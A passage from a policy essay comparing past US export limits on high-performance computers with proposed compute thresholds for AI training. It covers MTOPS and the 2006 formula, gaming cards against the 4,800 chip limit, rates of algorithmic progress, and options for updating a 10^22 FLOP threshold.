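Hoydysh spoke to the Senate for a group of computer companies that included Apple, so this is the industry's account. The law let a seller with a civilian customer notify the government and ship the computer after ten days if no agency objected. Officials let 828 of 938 proposed sales go ahead this way in the system's first year or so, according to evidence in the House Committee on Armed Services' *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (2000). But a procedure for selling one large machine to a university doesn't suit a shop that sells desktops. Congress later cut the six-month wait to 60 days.

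A separate Japanese rule caught Sony's PlayStation 2 in April 2000. Japan's trade ministry decided the games console could have military uses, partly because it processed images quickly, as a missile guidance system must. Exporters needed a permit for military-capable goods worth more than $472. A console cost $376, so anyone taking two abroad needed permission and faced up to five years in prison without it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*. Sony had already sold 1.4 million consoles. Within days the ministry was moving to simplify the procedure, as Hong (2000) reported in *Loosened Controls*.

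### Raising the limit without asking what was dangerous

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, thought the limits were failing and objected to the way presidents raised them. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) pointed out that people had linked ordinary computers into clusters scoring about 70,000 MTOPS. The limit on a single machine was then 28,000 MTOPS, so a foreign laboratory could buy uncontrolled computers and build a cluster two and a half times as powerful as the limit.

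GAO's auditors also complained that the President's reports to Congress said little about what a foreign army could do with faster machines. The government raised limits because it expected computers above them to become common. At the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000), a GAO official said that the government relied on manufacturers' forecasts instead of actual sales and had never defined "widely available". GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) criticised the rise to 190,000 for similar reasons. Some countries had struggled to build machines between the old limit and the new one, and could now buy them.

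That criticism matters for AI thresholds too. A limit that catches a machine on sale everywhere will burden many people and be hard to enforce, but the machine may still be dangerous. Gary Milhollin, who ran a group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, told the House committee that raising the notification level to 6,500 would almost certainly send at least 100 American computers to military or weapons sites.

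By January 2001 the Defense Department had concluded that it could no longer control computing power by controlling hardware. In Podesta, Reinsch and Deleon (2001), *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta*, officials said they had set the limit at 85,000 MTOPS, equivalent to 32 Pentium III chips, because relatively unskilled people could reach that level by linking uncontrolled computers. The administration wanted Congress to repeal the law that required a hardware limit, and planned to concentrate on controlling specialised military software.

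Congress didn't repeal it, but in 2006 the government changed the measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old measure, MTOPS, counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap PC chips had become good at because it helps with video and sound. The new formula counts only 64-bit floating-point operations, which matter for scientific work. It multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector computers, a specialised design with more military value, and by 0.3 for other types. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, so a non-vector computer could perform 2.5 trillion unweighted operations per second before an exporter needed a licence.

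This separated ordinary machines from military ones much better. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025, performs only about 1.6 trillion 64-bit operations per second, because games rarely need such precise numbers. With the lower weighting it would score about 0.5, still below a limit set 19 years earlier. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* records that the government has since raised the limit.

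MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) measured a computer's speed, so a new machine could exceed the limit before it was used. This can't happen with a threshold on total training compute, so MTOPS limits are more comparable to modern limits on chips.

### A gaming card above the AI chip limit

Games now use the same kind of low-precision arithmetic as AI, for example to sharpen images, so a limit on AI chips can't separate the two as neatly as the 2006 formula did. In October 2023 the United States tightened its export controls on chips with the rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It gives each chip a score called total processing performance, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence for export to China and some other countries.

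| Chip | Main market | Top 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | Data centres | 312 | 5,000 |
| H100 (2022) | Data centres | 989 | 15,800 |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | Games | 330 | 5,300 |
| RTX 4090 D (2023) | Games in China | 294 | 4,700 |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | Games | 419 | 6,700 |

The 4,800 limit is just low enough to include the A100, a leading AI chip in 2020. Two years later a gaming card, the RTX 4090, scored higher. Nvidia (2023) told investors that the new licensing requirement covered the RTX 4090 along with its data-centre chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the rule now covered many more chips than "just those chips needed to train frontier AI models".

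The score makes gaming cards look more capable than they are. They reach the speeds in the table only with a less accurate way of adding up results, and run at about half those speeds with the more accurate method that people normally use for training. They also have much less memory than data-centre chips, and the connections between cards are slower.

The rule treats consumer products more leniently. A chip that isn't "designed or marketed" for data centres is exempt from this control if it scores below 4,800, while some data-centre chips need a licence at scores as low as 1,600, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. Consumer chips at or above 4,800 can qualify for an exception that lets exporters notify the government in advance instead of applying for a licence, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). The government brought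 the rule into force early for Nvidia's A100, H100 and three related chips, but the RTX 4090 is not among those listed in Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs* (2023).

Nvidia then made a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with about a tenth fewer processing cores, which put it just below the limit. Chinese gamers lost little, but the limit also did little to restrict AI, because a Chinese AI company that wanted gaming cards could make up the difference by buying nine of the new version for every eight of the old.

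Cheaper cards are getting close as well. The RTX 5080, one step below the top of Nvidia's range, scores about 3,600, so a successor a third faster would reach the limit. American hobbyists can still buy any card because the rule covers only exports. But a domestic limit at the same level would already catch people who bought a card to play games.

### How faster cards change the margin at 10^22

Consumer hardware is approaching the training threshold of 10^22 FLOP much more slowly. Nvidia's fastest gaming card became nearly three times as fast at training between September 2020 (RTX 3090) and January 2025 (RTX 5090), an improvement of about 28% a year. The launch price rose from $1,499 to $1,999, so speed per dollar improved by only about 20% a year.

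One RTX 5090 would have to train for 3.8 years to reach 10^22 FLOP. If cards keep improving by 28% a year, it will be about 15 years before a single card can do this in a month. Karpathy's $800 run, a small hobby project, used one twenty-third of 10^22 FLOP. If the amount of compute a dollar buys grows by 20% to 28% a year, it would take 13 to 17 years for $800 to buy 10^22 FLOP.

Progress isn't always that smooth. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can immediately double a card's speed. Prices can also rise. Renting an H100 cost more in November 2026 than it did for Karpathy's run in 2025.

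Better hardware alone will therefore not bring most hobbyists up to the training threshold for a decade or more. Better training methods are a bigger problem, because they reduce the compute a dangerous system might need.

### How quickly better methods lower the compute needed

The threefold yearly fall that MIRI assumed comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who compared language models by how well they predicted text. They estimated that the compute needed halves every 5 to 14 months, so it could be falling 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

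At three times a year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 after about four years:

years = log(10^24 ÷ 10^22) ÷ log(3) = 2 ÷ 0.477 ≈ 4.2

The answer changes a great deal with the rate:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Time for 10^24 to become 10^22 | Time until one gaming card could do the run in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Reproductions of GPT-2, 2019 to 2026 | 10 years | 8 years |
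| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI's analysis of December 2025 | 13 months | 16 months |

The last column also assumes that gaming cards improve by 28% a year. The slowest rate is a rough calculation from one example, in which the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 25-fold between 2019 and January 2026.

These rates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked at text prediction, while MIRI's 60-fold figure comes from comparing models' scores on tests of ability. A developer can raise those scores with better data, fine-tuning or distillation, some of which hardly improve text prediction. These methods also help much more with copying an existing ability than with creating a new one, so the compute needed to match last year's best model could fall 60-fold while the compute needed to build superintelligence fell much more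 slowly.

The transformer, the design behind modern language models, has a bigger advantage over older designs in large training runs than in small ones. A rate of progress measured on large models may therefore overstate progress at hobbyist scale, which could be one reason the GPT-2 figure is so low.

Nobody knows which rate applies to the systems MIRI fears, or how much compute those systems would take today. If a dangerous system would take 10^26 FLOP with present methods, the compute needed would fall to 10^22 FLOP in about eight years at the threefold annual rate, and in just over two years at the 60-fold rate.

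The limit on unmonitored chips shrinks in the same way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that, at the threefold rate, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to keep the same protection. Starting from 16 H100s, they would need to monitor single H100s after two and a half years and single RTX 5090s after about four.

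### Restrict research, or let the line rise?

MIRI thinks nobody should monitor home computers, and it wants to restrict research so that the danger never reaches them. Steady progress would give some warning, but MIRI also worries about sudden jumps, such as the transformer. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed about sevenfold, as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute than current methods, and then a threshold based on today's models would offer little protection.

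In 2000, the computer industry drew the opposite conclusion from the spread of powerful machines. Hoydysh quoted a Defense Department advisory board, which said that trying to protect technology already available around the world was unhelpful at best and could weaken national security by harming the companies that supplied the armed forces. On this view, a limit should rise as the technology spreads, and lapse once it no longer keeps the technology from anyone.

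The government partly followed that advice. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe how in 2003 it stopped requiring licences for most exports of ordinary processor chips but kept restrictions on military buyers in countries such as China and Russia. An equivalent for AI would let anyone train a model of a certain size but still punish people who used one to cause harm.

Raising the limits on computers was easier to defend because a weapons programme needed more than a fast computer. Simulating a nuclear explosion also takes specialised programs and data from real tests, both of which governments keep secret. The Defense Department could give up controlling hardware because it still had some control over the software. But much of the knowledge needed to train AI models is public, and anyone can download a trained model. If dangerous AI ever needed only public methods and a gaming PC, governments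 could not rely on similar secrets to control it.

MIRI's research restrictions aim to stop the most dangerous methods from being invented. Like the 2001 policy, they control knowledge when hardware becomes too common to control. But the officials in Podesta and colleagues were talking about a small set of programs that were mostly classified already. MIRI would have to restrict work that thousands of researchers now do openly, which it acknowledges is controversial and "normally a bad idea".

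People who would let the line rise can also argue that society adapts to dangerous technology by building defences, such as better computer security. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* replies that attackers may strike before the defences are ready, and that some threats, possibly including biological weapons, may be much harder to defend against than to create. Adaptation seems a reasonable plan for an AI that helps criminals write convincing emails, but it is a poor one for a system that could permanently take control from people, because nobody would get a second chance to improve the defences.

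Whether to raise or lower the threshold over time therefore depends on its purpose. A government should raise it as more people pass it if the aim is to supervise only the most advanced developers, but lower it if the aim is to prevent a particular danger that takes less and less compute to create. Eventually, any threshold low enough to cover that danger will also cover hobbyists.

### Ways of updating the number

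A regulator can change a threshold when it sees a need, review it on fixed dates, or tie it to some measurement so that it moves automatically. Here is what each could do to 10^22 over five years:

| Method | Likely direction | 10^22 after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's discretion | Either | Depends on the regulator |
| Scheduled review | Either | Depends on the reviewer |
| Tied to the fastest gaming card, rising 28% a year | Up | 3.5 × 10^22 |
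| Tied to the compute needed for a given ability, falling threefold a year | Down | 4 × 10^19 |
| A tenth of the largest training run so far | Up | Above 10^25 |

Under MIRI's draft, governments could lower the 10^22 threshold if methods kept improving, or raise it if the research ban worked and models at that level stayed harmless. American presidents also had discretion over computer export limits, and they raised the Tier 3 limits every time they changed them. Companies asking for higher limits could show sales figures, while people who wanted lower ones could only point to possible future harm.

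Officials can also forget to update a threshold. In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that a figure of 500 MTOPS in its rules for handling licence applications had been "repeatedly overlooked" while the main limits rose.

Setting a fixed date for reviewing the threshold makes the review less likely to be forgotten. A yearly review would be frequent enough for hobbyists, because a 28% improvement in gaming cards makes little difference to someone who uses a twentieth of the threshold. It may be too infrequent for safety, because if the compute needed for a dangerous system fell 60-fold a year, the threshold could be 60 times too high by the next review.

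A waiting period after the review adds to the delay, and who it harms depends on whether the threshold is being raised or lowered. When the United States raised its limits, Apple lost sales because of the six-month wait. If a regulator were lowering a threshold to stop a dangerous model, the same wait would give developers six months to train it.

Tying the threshold automatically to consumer hardware is simple, since anyone can look up the speed of the latest gaming card. It would keep hobbyists at roughly the same distance from the line, but would let everyone else train larger models each year with better methods. Tying the threshold to a tenth of the largest training run would immediately exempt small developers and would give up MIRI's aim of supervising models at 10^22.

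Lowering the threshold as training methods improve would do more to stop dangerous models from falling below it, but it would soon catch hobbyists. If the threshold fell threefold a year, 10^22 operations would drop to about 4 × 10^19 in five years, the amount used in Karpathy's $73 run. At 60-fold a year, that would take 16 months. Regulators would also have to choose a rate, and the available estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.
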